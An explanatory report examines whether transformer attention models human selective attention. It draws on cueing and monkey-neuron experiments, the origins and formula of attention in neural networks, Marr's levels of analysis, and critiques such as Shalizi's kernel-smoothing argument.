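# Transformer attention as a model of human cognition: is it a mechanism that brains share?

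## What does attention mean in a brain, and what does it mean in a network?

The word "attention" has two technical meanings. In psychology and neuroscience, it is the ability of people and animals to favour some information over the rest for perception, thought or action, as when a listener follows one voice in a noisy room. In machine learning, it is an operation in an artificial neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. The operation combines stored lists of numbers, giving more weight to those more similar to another list, called the query. It is the central component of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

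Researchers in both fields have asked whether attention in a transformer can serve as a model of attention in a brain, and whether the two share a mechanism or only a name. Using one word for both makes that question hard to discuss, so this report calls the biological ability "selective attention" and the network operation "transformer attention."

### Selective attention

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes the core of attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. Psychologists dispute the definition, and some deny that the word refers to a single thing, but it has a fairly concrete meaning in experiments.

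The most obvious way to select visual information is to move the eyes, since only the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, resolves fine detail. Psychologists call this overt attention. People can also favour one part of a scene while keeping their eyes still, which is called covert attention. Covert attention is more useful in the laboratory because the image on the retina can be identical on two trials, so any difference in performance must come from how the brain processes it.

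Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, measured covert attention with a simple task. Twelve volunteers kept their eyes on the centre of a screen and pressed a key as soon as a letter appeared, 7 degrees to the left or right. About a second earlier, a cue appeared at the centre. If the cue was an arrow, the letter appeared on the side it pointed to 80% of the time, and if it was a plus sign, both sides were equally likely. On about a quarter of trials no letter appeared, which discouraged people from pressing early.

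On average, volunteers took 249 milliseconds to respond when the letter appeared where the arrow pointed, 266 after a plus sign and 297 when the arrow pointed the wrong way. Compared with the plus sign, a correct arrow sped up responses by 17 milliseconds and a misleading one slowed them by 31. These differences are small, but volunteers could not have produced them by preparing a left or right response, because they pressed the same key whichever side the letter was on. Eye movements do not explain the effect either. In an earlier version of the task, the team monitored the eyes and found movements of more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and these made no difference to the result.

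On some trials the cue also showed which letter was likely to appear. This made almost no difference to detection speed, unlike knowing the location. Volunteers took an average of 267 milliseconds to detect an expected letter and 270 to detect an unexpected one. In another experiment, volunteers had to judge whether a square was above or below a line. The location cue still made them faster, with no significant change in their errors, which is evidence that they were not simply trading accuracy for speed.

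Posner and colleagues also tested whether people could prepare for two places at once. They told volunteers which of four positions was most likely and which was second most likely. When the second position was next to the first, responses there were nearly as fast as at the most likely one. When another position lay between them, most of the advantage disappeared. The results fitted an older metaphor of attention as a spotlight, whose single beam can widen or move but does not easily split.

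Neuroscientists record from single neurons in monkeys to see what happens to signals inside the brain, which reaction times cannot show. The best-known early study is Moran and Desimone's *Selective attention gates visual processing in the extrastriate cortex* (1985). It uses the concept of a receptive field, the region of the visual scene where a stimulus can change a neuron's firing. In the later stages of the visual system, these fields are large and often contain several objects.

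The experiment put two stimuli inside one neuron's receptive field. One was effective, meaning the neuron fired strongly when it appeared alone, and the other was ineffective. Sereno (1990) describes the task in *Commentary on Moran and Desimone's 'spotlight in V4'*. A monkey saw two coloured bars at two locations, then, after a delay, two more bars at the same locations. It had to compare the first and second bars at one location and ignore the other location. It earned a drop of water by releasing a lever immediately if the bars matched, but had to hold on for 700 milliseconds if they differed. The monkey kept its gaze in one place throughout.

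The neuron fired strongly when the monkey attended to the effective stimulus, but its response dropped sharply when the monkey attended to the ineffective one, even though the effective stimulus was still in the receptive field. Moran and Desimone found this effect in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage important for recognising objects. They did not find it in the striate cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. They proposed that the neurons behaved as if their receptive fields had shrunk around the attended stimulus.

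Desimone arrived at this design because the first neuron he recorded had a receptive field too large to leave room for a stimulus outside it. He recalls in his memoir, in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, that he had planned to put one stimulus inside the field and one outside, as earlier studies had done. He also writes that the 1985 study seemed to show, mistakenly, that attention had no effect in V4 when only one of the two stimuli was in the receptive field. His laboratory later found an effect when the task was harder, although it was much smaller than with two competing stimuli inside the field. According to Lindsay, studies typically find that a neuron's firing rate rises by 20% to 30% when a monkey attends to the place covered by the neuron's receptive field.

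The 1985 result has a more serious ambiguity. In most of the data, the effective stimulus stayed at one location and the ineffective one at the other. If the bars on the left were always red, a monkey attending to the left might also have been attending to red. Moran and Desimone knew this and ran a second version in which the stimuli swapped places at random. The effect survived, but Sereno points out that it was much smaller, which suggests that attention to features such as colour had produced a good part of the original effect. The monkeys also had to remember the colour or orientation of the first bar, so even in the second version they may have been looking for a feature by the time the later bars appeared.

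So attention to a place and attention to a feature can produce much the same change in a neuron. Researchers distinguish three forms of selective attention by what it selects:

- **Spatial attention** favours a location, whatever appears there. Posner's arrows direct it.
- **Feature-based attention** favours a property, such as a colour or shape, wherever it appears. Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, open with the example of a person who must report the letters in one colour and disregard the others.
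- **Object-based attention** favours a whole object, including parts of it that no cue has marked. To test for it, experimenters cue one part of an object and compare responses to targets elsewhere on that object with responses to targets on another. HED, a set of standard labels for experiments, lists this as a variant of Posner's task.

*Visual attention mediated by biased competition in extrastriate visual cortex* (Desimone, 1998) reviews recordings that clearly show feature-based selection. Monkeys saw a picture, looked at a blank screen for 1.5 or 3 seconds, and then had to find the same picture in an array. The picture could be anywhere in the array, so the monkeys could not use location to find it. During the blank interval, neurons in the inferior temporal cortex that responded strongly to the remembered picture already fired more than usual. When the array appeared, the 88 recorded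 neurons at first responded equally well whether the picture that strongly activated them was the target or a distractor. By about 170 milliseconds the responses had separated, staying high if that picture was the target and falling if it was a distractor. Desimone's explanation is that stimuli compete for the responses of neurons and that the brain can bias this competition by place or by feature.

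The other common distinction concerns what directs attention. Attention is goal-driven, or top-down, when a person follows an arrow in the middle of a screen because they understand it and want to respond quickly. It is stimulus-driven, or bottom-up, when a sudden flash or a single red shape among black ones draws it without any instruction. The two can conflict. People told to look at a particular target sometimes look at a conspicuous distractor first, as Lindsay notes, and a flash in the wrong place can worsen performance on the person's task. A flash influences covert attention for only roughly 80 to 130 milliseconds after it appears.

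### From translation to the transformer

None of this research was done with artificial networks in mind. Desimone wanted to know why visual neurons in anaesthetised monkeys responded so unreliably, though he jokes that he would love to say he had foreseen the attention layers of transformers.

Attention in neural networks began as a fix for machine translation. Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) recounts that in 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, a 23-year-old intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, had the task of helping a computer translate English into French. Neural translators at the time used an encoder to compress the source sentence into a single vector, which is a list of numbers, and a decoder to produce the translation from that vector. The vector had the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one, and translations of long sentences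 were poor.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck by keeping one vector for every word of the source. Before the decoder produces each word, a small network scores how well every stored vector matches the decoder's current state. The model turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder uses the weighted average of the stored vectors to choose the word.

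The average is useful because translation is rarely word for word. When the decoder translates "the man" as "l'homme", the correct French article depends on "man", since "the" could also become "le", "la" or "les". Weights let the decoder use information about both words, while a strict pairing would supply only "the".

The new mechanism substantially improved translation as measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's output matches human translations. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the score on the full test set rose from 17.82 to 26.75. A model with the new mechanism trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the older design trained on sentences of up to 50. Kyunghyun Cho, the second author, has said that he sensed the idea would work as soon as Bahdanau sketched it on paper, according to SuperDataScience's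 *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*.

The word "attention" plays little part in the original paper. The title refers to learning to "align", the abstract describes a "soft-search", and the model is called RNNsearch. "Attention" appears in the description of the decoder, after the equations, where Bahdanau and colleagues write, "Intuitively, this implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder." Their reference list contains work on translation, speech, handwriting and neural networks, but nothing on the psychology or neuroscience of attention. This suggests that they used the word as an intuitive description of what the weights do and did not build the mechanism from a theory of human attention, though everyday experience of attending may still have inspired the idea.

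Bahdanau's translator still contained recurrent networks, which are slow because they process a sentence one word at a time, with each step depending on the one before. Three years later, in *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent networks and used only attention to move information between words. They called this design the transformer. It reached a BLEU score of 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems, and it took much less time to train because it handles all the words of a training sentence at once.

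### The formula

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text, or small patches in an image. The network represents each token as a vector and computes three more vectors from it. The *query* determines what counts as a match. The *key* is what the network compares with queries. The *value* is the content that a token contributes if it matches. In Bahdanau's design, one stored vector served as both key and value. The transformer separates them, so the features used to find a token can differ from those it passes on.

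Vaswani and colleagues write the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers (matrices) with one query, key or value in each row. The small T means that K's rows become columns, so that matrix multiplication compares each query with each key. The product QKᵀ is a table of scores with a row for every query and a column for every key. Each score is a dot product, calculated by multiplying the first number in the query by the first number in the key, the second by the second and so on, and adding the results. The score is high when the two vectors are large and point in similar directions.

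The symbol d_k is the number of values in each query and key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from getting too large. If the values in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. In the original transformer d_k was 64, so unscaled scores would typically be about 8 in size, and dividing by √64 = 8 reduces that to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large scores would push the softmax into a range where the network learns very slowly.

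Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum across the row. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so one item can gain a larger share only if others lose some. Multiplying the weights by V then gives a weighted average of the values.

Suppose queries and keys have four numbers each, so √d_k = 2. The query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the three keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, each value is a single number instead of a vector.

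| Item | Dot product | Scaled score | e to that power | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Total | | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 7.10 |

The output is about 7.1 (the contributions use unrounded weights). It is closest to the value of the best match, but the third item still affects it despite a score of zero. Without the scaling step, the scores would have been 4, 2 and 0. The first item would then have received about 87% of the weight, and the output would have been about 8.7.

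This calculation does not use an item's position in the sequence. Two matching words at opposite ends of a sentence can share most of the weight while the words between them get very little, unlike the single beam in Posner's results. The formula alone also cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so Vaswani and colleagues add a pattern of numbers to each token's vector to mark its position.

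In *self-attention*, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Each token has its own query, and its output is a mixture of values from the whole sequence, including its own. In "The animal was tired because it had run", the output at "it" can include information from "animal". The transformer's decoder also uses Bahdanau's arrangement, in which the queries come from the translation so far and the keys and values come from the source sentence.

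When a network generates text, it must not use words it has yet to produce. A mask prevents this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If item 3 in the example were a later token, the other two items would have weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output would be 7.3.

A single weighted average can blur together information that a network needs to keep separate, such as which word is the subject of a verb and which word a pronoun refers to. Transformers therefore run several attention operations in parallel, called *heads*. Each head computes its own queries, keys and values with its own learned matrices, and the network joins the heads' outputs and passes them through one more matrix. The original model had eight heads in each attention step. Vaswani and colleagues inspected them and found that different heads had learned different tasks,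 and that many showed patterns related to sentence structure.

A *layer* combines an attention step with a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. The original encoder and decoder had six layers each, and each decoder layer had two attention steps, for a total of 144 heads. Each step adds its output to the vector it received. By the second layer, the vector at a word's position already contains information from other words, so a high attention weight on that position is not necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

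In a transformer, "weights" can mean two kinds of number. Training sets the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and these weights stay fixed while the network is in use. The network computes attention weights afresh for every input. This basic design has lasted, and *Machine Learning*, a textbook from December 2025, still presents the transformer through scaled dot products and multiple heads.

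Attention in a transformer is an operation defined by an equation, so anyone with access to the model can print out every attention weight for a given sentence. Selective attention in a person is a capacity that researchers infer from behaviour and neural recordings. Posner, Cohen and Rafal, in *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, write that shifts of covert attention "can be inferred" from how efficiently people detect targets at a cued place compared with other places. Recordings like Moran and Desimone's add evidence about what changes in the neurons. A brain might achieve similar results to a transformer by carrying out something like its equation, or by quite different steps.

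## Why compare brains and networks through attention?

Anyone who compares selective attention with transformer attention needs a better reason than the shared word. The usual reasons fit together into a short argument:

1. Brains and transformers both have to settle which information affects which computation.
2. Both do this by weighting: how much an item counts depends on the context.
3. The transformer's method is an exact equation, and networks that use it perform well on tasks that people also do, such as understanding language.
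4. Transformer attention is therefore a candidate hypothesis about how the brain does it.

The premise that brains and transformers must both select information is hard to dispute. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention* that only a fraction of sensory input guides behaviour. A transformer interpreting "it" needs information from some earlier words and not from others. In *From Cognition to Computation*, Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) describe two similarities between people and transformers, selection and the use of context. People recognise a loaf of bread faster in a kitchen than on a beach, and a transformer adjusts its vector for each word according to the words around it.

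The argument depends mainly on the claim about weighting. Without it, the argument is only that brains and transformers face a similar problem and that transformers handle it well. The same would be true of a successful program that worked in an entirely different way.

The claim could mean only that context changes how much each item counts. This is true of brains, since the neurons Moran and Desimone recorded responded differently to the same two bars depending on which one the monkey was attending to. It is also true of a hearing aid that turns down sound from the noisiest direction. A stricter reading is that the brain compares something like a query with something like keys, turns the results into shares and uses those shares to average the values. That would be a real discovery, but it is the hypothesis being tested, so it cannot also be a premise.

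In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) warn about claims that are true only because they are loose. Their example is the claim that the brain, like a deep network, computes by transforming its input nonlinearly. They write that this must be true, but it is true of everything the brain does, so it explains neither what the brain computes nor how.

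The argument still holds on the loose reading because it concludes only that transformer attention is worth testing as an account of the brain, without giving any reason to expect the tests to support it.

An exact equation helps with testing because it makes definite predictions that an experiment can contradict. Some theories of selective attention exist mainly in words. Lindsay notes that researchers sometimes use Desimone's idea of biased competition just to guide intuition, although others have built working versions. The transformer is not the only exact model, however. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a computational model designed for the visual system from the start. The paper also states that the field still lacks a single model connecting spatial, feature-based and object-based attention,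 so anyone proposing how the brain does it has to specify which kind they mean.

### Name, function, algorithm and circuit

Someone who says that brains and transformers both use attention could mean that they share a name, a function, an algorithm or a circuit. The neuroscientist David Marr developed the standard way of distinguishing the last three. He argued that to understand any information-processing device completely, we must understand it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register (Marr, 1982).

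The *computational* level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Marr points out that these conditions define addition.

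The *algorithmic* level covers how the device represents its input and output, and the procedure that turns the input into the output. A cash register usually represents prices in ordinary decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as wires and transistors.

Marr stressed that the levels are only loosely connected. Several algorithms can compute the same function, and very different devices can run the same algorithm. One of his examples is a tic-tac-toe machine that two people built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It uses a standard algorithm that cannot lose. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*, meaning that different physical systems can carry out the same computation.

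Addition also shows how each of the four claims can hold while the next one fails:

- An adder is a snake, and it is also an electronic circuit that adds numbers. The two share a name but no function.
- A child who adds by counting on her fingers gets the same totals as a cash register. They share a function but not an algorithm.
- A child who writes the numbers in columns and carries digits may be using the cash register's algorithm, as Marr says, but she does it with neurons. They share an algorithm but not a circuit.

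Two cash registers of the same model share all four. For attention, the claims look like this:

| Claim | What it says about attention | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Shared name | Both fields call what they study "attention" | None |
| Shared function | Both systems make some information count for more than the rest | Computational |
| Shared algorithm | The brain also matches a query against keys and averages the values accordingly | Algorithmic |
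| Shared circuit | Particular neurons and connections play the roles of queries, keys and values | Implementational |

If brains and transformers share a mechanism, in the sense that the same steps produce the same effect, they must share at least an algorithm. They can't literally share a circuit, since transformers run on chips, so the claim worth discussing is that their parts correspond. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) treats these two questions separately. It describes an attention head as an abstract type of system that different materials could embody, and cites a design that performs self-attention in analogue electronics. It then asks whether columns of pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex, could do the same job. The paper does not assume that real columns already do, and showing that neurons could run an algorithm would not establish that they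 run it.

A shared function is weaker evidence for a shared algorithm if different mechanisms often produce the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. The idea entered the philosophy of mind in 1967, when Hilary Putnam argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain although their brains are unlikely to be in the same kind of state. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on brain structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

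Polger also reports growing doubt about such cases. In a well-known experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. Sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. If a function usually requires one kind of mechanism, a shared function is better evidence of a shared mechanism than Putnam's argument suggests. But the ferret case gives little reason to think that transformers and brains share a mechanism, because the rewired and normal ferrets grew their brains from the same genes, while a transformer has neither the ancestry nor the development of an animal.

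### Who defends which claim

The most widely supported view is that attention in brains and networks shares a function. *Rethinking Intelligence* (2026) describes this function as selective information routing and accepts that brains and networks implement it differently. In *Understanding Attention*, Sawant and Singh (2020) propose Marr's levels as a common framework for the fields that study the two kinds of attention, hoping to eventually unify their ideas. However, they call the current relationship between the two kinds unclear.

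Lindsay's review finds that some forms of artificial attention resemble biological attention more than others. Bahdanau's translator is similar because its weights follow the decoder's changing needs. Self-attention, the form transformers rely on most, has less in common with biology in her view. It reduces the role of recurrence, which the brain depends on to process sequences. It also lets words influence one another without any obvious top-down signal from the part of the network that produces the output. Under some conditions it does no more than a convolution, a standard step in image processing that applies the same small filter across an image.

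Lindsay finds that self-attention's nearest counterpart in psychology is priming, in which one stimulus changes how a person processes the next. For example, people may recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". She sees the closest match between brains and networks in visual spatial attention. Some networks process an image in a series of glimpses, much as people move their eyes, and others scale up activity at chosen locations, much as covert attention does in visual cortex. The networks she describes in this comparison are convolutional or recurrent, not transformers.

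In December 2022 a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, brought the fields together. The workshop's abstract, NeurIPS's *All Things Attention*, calls attention "far from a clear or unified concept", notes that each field formalises it differently, and makes no claim of a shared mechanism. The organisers hoped for AI systems that generalise more like people, and for better computational models of human behaviour that involves attention. The abstract also describes machine-learning researchers as inspired by cognitive attention, though Bahdanau's paper gives little sign of that. Ashish Vaswani, the first author of the transformer paper, was on one of the panels (NeurIPS, *Panel II (virtual)*, 2022). One speaker raised a puzzle for anyone who explains attention by scarce resources, which is that attention has proved useful in machines even though they do not necessarily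 share the mind's limits (NeurIPS, *Attention as Interpretable Information Processing in Machine Learning Systems*, the talk's abstract).

*Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), an August essay by a neuroscientist who blogs under that name, argues that transformers are the best computational model available of language and reasoning, that they work remarkably well in absolute terms, and that their design is simple and elegant. However, the essay lists "attention" among the field's confusing terms, because neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use the word to mean something very different.

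Neuroskeptic does not think that transformer attention models selective attention, but considers it an open question whether the brain uses something analogous to a transformer for complex thought. These views are consistent because the brain could use such an algorithm for something other than selective attention, such as retrieving memories.

Neuroskeptic also answers two common objections. The first is that transformers are biologically implausible. Neuroskeptic replies that a few researchers have suggested how neurons might implement them, including König and Negrello, who propose a version for the cortex. The second is that engineers designed transformers to translate text, not to model brains. Neuroskeptic replies that the engineers were still trying to reproduce something brains do, and may have "stumbled upon" a brain-like model. How likely that is depends on how much a network's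 success reveals about the brain.

### What success shows

A network's good performance on a human task proves that its method is sufficient for the task, but not that people use the same method. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and tell the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Nobody could learn how the clockwork one works by opening the digital one.

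Guest and Martin argue that neuroscientists who compare brains with networks often commit a fallacy called affirming the consequent. A model that works as people do should match human data, but a model that works differently could match it too. Guest and Martin also find that researchers treat failures differently from successes. When an invisible change to a photograph makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, researchers tend to conclude that the network needs improvement rather than that it was never like a brain.

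Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, discuss Centaur, a transformer trained to predict people's choices across hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicts the choices of new participants better than classical cognitive models do. But critics found that it sometimes predicts accurately without being given the task, which any participant would need, by picking up regularities in the sequence of choices. Serre and Pavlick compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the motions of the planets well from a false theory of what moved them.

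A language model's success establishes what philosophers of science call a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes one way that something could come about. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) treats language models this way and adds that such an explanation becomes more credible when models with different designs behave in the same way. That may strengthen the case for language models in general, but if networks with and without attention behave alike, attention is not what explains the behaviour.

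Defenders can accept all of this and still argue that attention is better than the alternatives. Scientists rarely prove a mechanism outright, and usually prefer the best hypothesis they have. Neuroskeptic argues that every rival model does worse on language and reasoning. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest to predict brain responses to films, accepts that prediction and explanation are different goals, but argues that ranking models by their predictions helps researchers decide between competing hypotheses and suggests new ones.

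This reply is partly persuasive. A model that cannot understand a sentence cannot fully explain how people do, so the poor performance of rival models counts against them. But comparing whole networks does not show how much of the result is due to attention, because a transformer also contains feed-forward layers and learns from enormous amounts of text.

A network's success also depends partly on how well it runs on computer chips. Recurrent networks train slowly on them, which is partly why Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence. Marr observed that different algorithms suit different hardware, and that brains have far more connections per component than conventional computers. If a recurrent model does worse because it runs slowly on chips, that isn't evidence against it as a hypothesis about the brain. Lindsay draws a similar lesson from the transformer, which translated better than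 earlier networks but resembled the brain less.

Marr's own research suggests a better way to use performance as evidence. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for the same problem, matching the images from the two eyes, which people do to see depth. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm, not the first. Such experiments can distinguish between algorithms because, as Marr explains, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach their limits or lack critical information. So when comparing transformer attention with human cognition, the mistakes that people and networks make are more informative than the tasks on which both succeed.

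## Does transformer attention do the job of human attention?

Brains and transformers both give some information more weight than the rest, but human selective attention does several more specific jobs. It copes with limited capacity, shuts out distractions, follows the person's goals, responds to sudden events, moves from one thing to another and helps guide action. A transformer might do only some of these. Some differences might be matters of degree that different learned parameters could remove, while others might follow from the attention equation itself.

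### Shalizi's objection

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) that transformer attention is a form of kernel smoothing and that "attention" is the wrong name for it. He warns that these are working notes with no claim to authority, but the argument does not depend on his authority because most of it is algebra.

Kernel smoothing estimates an unknown value from known ones. E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published the method in 1964. Suppose someone wants to know the temperature in a village without a weather station. Averaging the readings from several stations, with more weight on the closer ones, is usually better than copying the reading from the nearest one. The kernel is the function that turns closeness into weight. If three stations report 20, 16 and 12 degrees and the kernel gives them weights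 of 4, 2 and 2, the estimate is (4 × 20 + 2 × 16 + 2 × 12) / 8 = 17 degrees.

In general, the estimate at a new point x₀ is

Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σ K(xᵢ, x₀)

where the xᵢ are the known points, the yᵢ are their values and K is the kernel. Nothing requires the points to be places. They can be vectors, and the kernel can be e raised to the power of their scaled dot product, after a learned matrix has transformed each vector. The formula is then transformer attention, with x₀ supplying the query, the xᵢ the keys and the yᵢ the values. Multiple heads are several smoothers with different kernels. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues with the first published statement of this result, in 2019.

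Shalizi objects to the name "attention" for two reasons. Human attention is selective, but kernel smoothing gives some weight to every item. What people attend to also depends on their current state, while the weights in kernel smoothing depend only on how similar the new point is to the stored ones. He calls the name "at best a joke" and an example of what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics, the habit of naming part of a program after the mental ability its author hopes it has. But he finds it humbling that researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like today's language models.

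The algebra alone does not show that brains work differently, because a brain could also be smoothing. Some psychological models of memory used a similar kind of weighting decades before the transformer. So the objection depends on the two complaints.

Rotating all the queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product, and so every output, unchanged. Two networks could therefore behave identically with quite different queries and keys. Likewise, a brain could perform the same operation without containing any particular query vector, as long as something in it produced the same scores.

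### Shutting things out

The first complaint is strictly correct, since only a mask in the formula can reduce a weight to exactly zero. But a network can learn larger queries and keys, which spread the scores further apart. The table shows the earlier example of three items with values of 10, 0 and 5, with the scaled scores multiplied by 5 and then by 10.

| Scaled scores | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Output |
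|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 7.10 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 9.93 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 9.9995 |

In the last row the operation has practically picked one item and dropped the others.

People are less selective than Shalizi's contrast suggests. In 1958 Donald Broadbent proposed that attention works as a filter that blocks whatever a person is not attending to. Zhao and colleagues recount that Anne Treisman modified the theory in 1964, proposing that attention weakens unattended information without removing it. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* also allows that human selection may be graded.

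Brain recordings from people listening to one of two simultaneous conversations support the graded view. Puffay, Mischler and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context*, studied three epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains. The patients followed whichever conversation started first and pressed a button when they heard a repeated word. They caught 67% to 75% of the repeats in that conversation and at most 8% in the other.

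The team then used an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from features of the stimulus or of a network. The features were vectors that the language model Mistral-7B computed for each word in the transcripts. To estimate how much context the brain's response to a word reflected, the team varied how many preceding tokens Mistral could use.

In two patients, predictions for the attended conversation kept improving as the context grew to the full preceding transcript. Predictions for the ignored conversation stopped improving at about 10 tokens of context and got worse between 15 and 50. This suggests that the two patients' brains kept track of the last few words of the ignored conversation, but not its longer context. The third patient showed neither pattern, perhaps because the electrodes covered little of the frontal lobe and responded weakly.

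Three patients are weak evidence, especially since one did not fit the pattern, and studies with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) have tended to find less. For example, *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention* (Anderson et al., 2024) found that a speech network's deeper layers predicted EEG better than its early layers only when listeners were attending to the speech. Puffay and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in EEG. This is plausible, but a larger study with implanted electrodes would have to confirm it.

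Exclusion within a given input is therefore a matter of degree, since human selection can leave some trace of what it rejects and transformer attention can leave almost none. But the study's method shows a different gap, because the patients selected one conversation from a mixture of sounds, while the researchers gave Mistral a separate transcript of each conversation. Mistral applied the same transformer attention to both transcripts. The researchers shortened the context themselves, by changing Mistral's mask so that each word could draw on only the last few tokens.

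### Goals and interruptions

Shalizi's second complaint, that the operation depends only on similarity, holds in a transformer's first layer, where the query at each word depends only on the word and its position. The complaint is misleading for later layers, because there the operation measures similarity to a query that depends on the task. Suppose a prompt says "List the cities in this letter" and the letter follows. From the second layer on, the vector at each word of the letter can contain information from the instruction, so the queries computed from it can give more weight to place names. If the prompt had asked for dates, the same letter would produce different queries and different attention weights.

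Zhao and colleagues see a larger difference. They write that training alone shapes where a transformer's attention goes, and that its information flows in one direction, from simple features to complex ones. The first claim needs qualifying, because the prompt also shapes the attention weights. The second is true of a single pass through the network, in which later layers cannot change what earlier ones did. In the brain, higher regions alter the activity of sensory regions. A language model has a limited substitute, since each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next pass.

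Zhao and colleagues also point out that people decide what to attend to based on their own beliefs and intentions. In the letter example, the goal comes from the user.

Gros (2025) argues in *From generative AI to the brain* that a full account of attention must include the loop between generating top-down signals and processing them. Neuroscientists usually study how these signals affect sensory areas separately from how the brain generates them. In artificial networks, which produce their own queries, engineers cannot separate the two because parts trained separately develop incompatible codes.

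This partly answers Shalizi, because it means that the attention operation should be judged together with the network that supplies the query. It also limits what the transformer can explain. The equation takes the query as given, so it leaves out how a goal comes to direct attention, which is much of what psychologists want to know about goal-driven attention. The attention operation alone has no goals, although a whole transformer can follow them and differs from people mainly in how it acquires them.

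Stimulus-driven attention needs no goal, and Gros suggests that it could be a variant of self-attention with a narrower range. Transformer attention favours items that match, but its learned matrices determine what counts as a match and can make dissimilar items match. It could therefore favour a conspicuous item, which stands out by being different.

Suppose a network codes red as 1 and black as −1, and calculates each attention score as −3 times the product of the two shapes' codes. In a display of nine black shapes and one red one, each black shape's query gives the red shape a score of 3 and every black shape −3, so the red shape gets about 98% of that query's attention weight. If the colours swap, the lone black shape gets the same share from each red one. A single head can therefore favour the odd one out, whichever colour it is.

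This leaves out the conflict between a conspicuous item and a person's goal. In *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction*, Sapountzis, Antoniadou and Gregoriou (2025) recorded from the frontal eye field, at the front of the brain, and the lateral intraparietal area, at the side, while macaques searched for a target. In both areas, some neurons responded more strongly to a conspicuous distractor and a separate group responded less strongly.

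A softmax has no such separate populations, since favouring one item reduces the others' shares in the same step. In listeners, enhancement and suppression may be different processes. *Attentional engagement with target and distractor streams predicts speech comprehension* points out that stronger tracking of the attended talker could come from enhancing that talker or suppressing the other. A transformer could still learn to be distractible, and other heads or layers could learn to counteract it. But training would have to make salient events compete with a goal, because nothing in the attention equation does.

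### Limits and shifts

The clearest difference in principle is capacity. People can miss things in plain view when they are concentrating on something else, and the usual explanation is that the brain has limited capacity. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, viewers counted basketball passes in a video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

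Transformer attention does not save work in the way that human attention does. The network has to compare each query with every key it can reach before it can give any token more weight, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Attention is one of the larger sources of computation in a standard transformer. Zhao and colleagues accordingly describe it as a way of extracting relationships from data rather than a solution to a processing limit.

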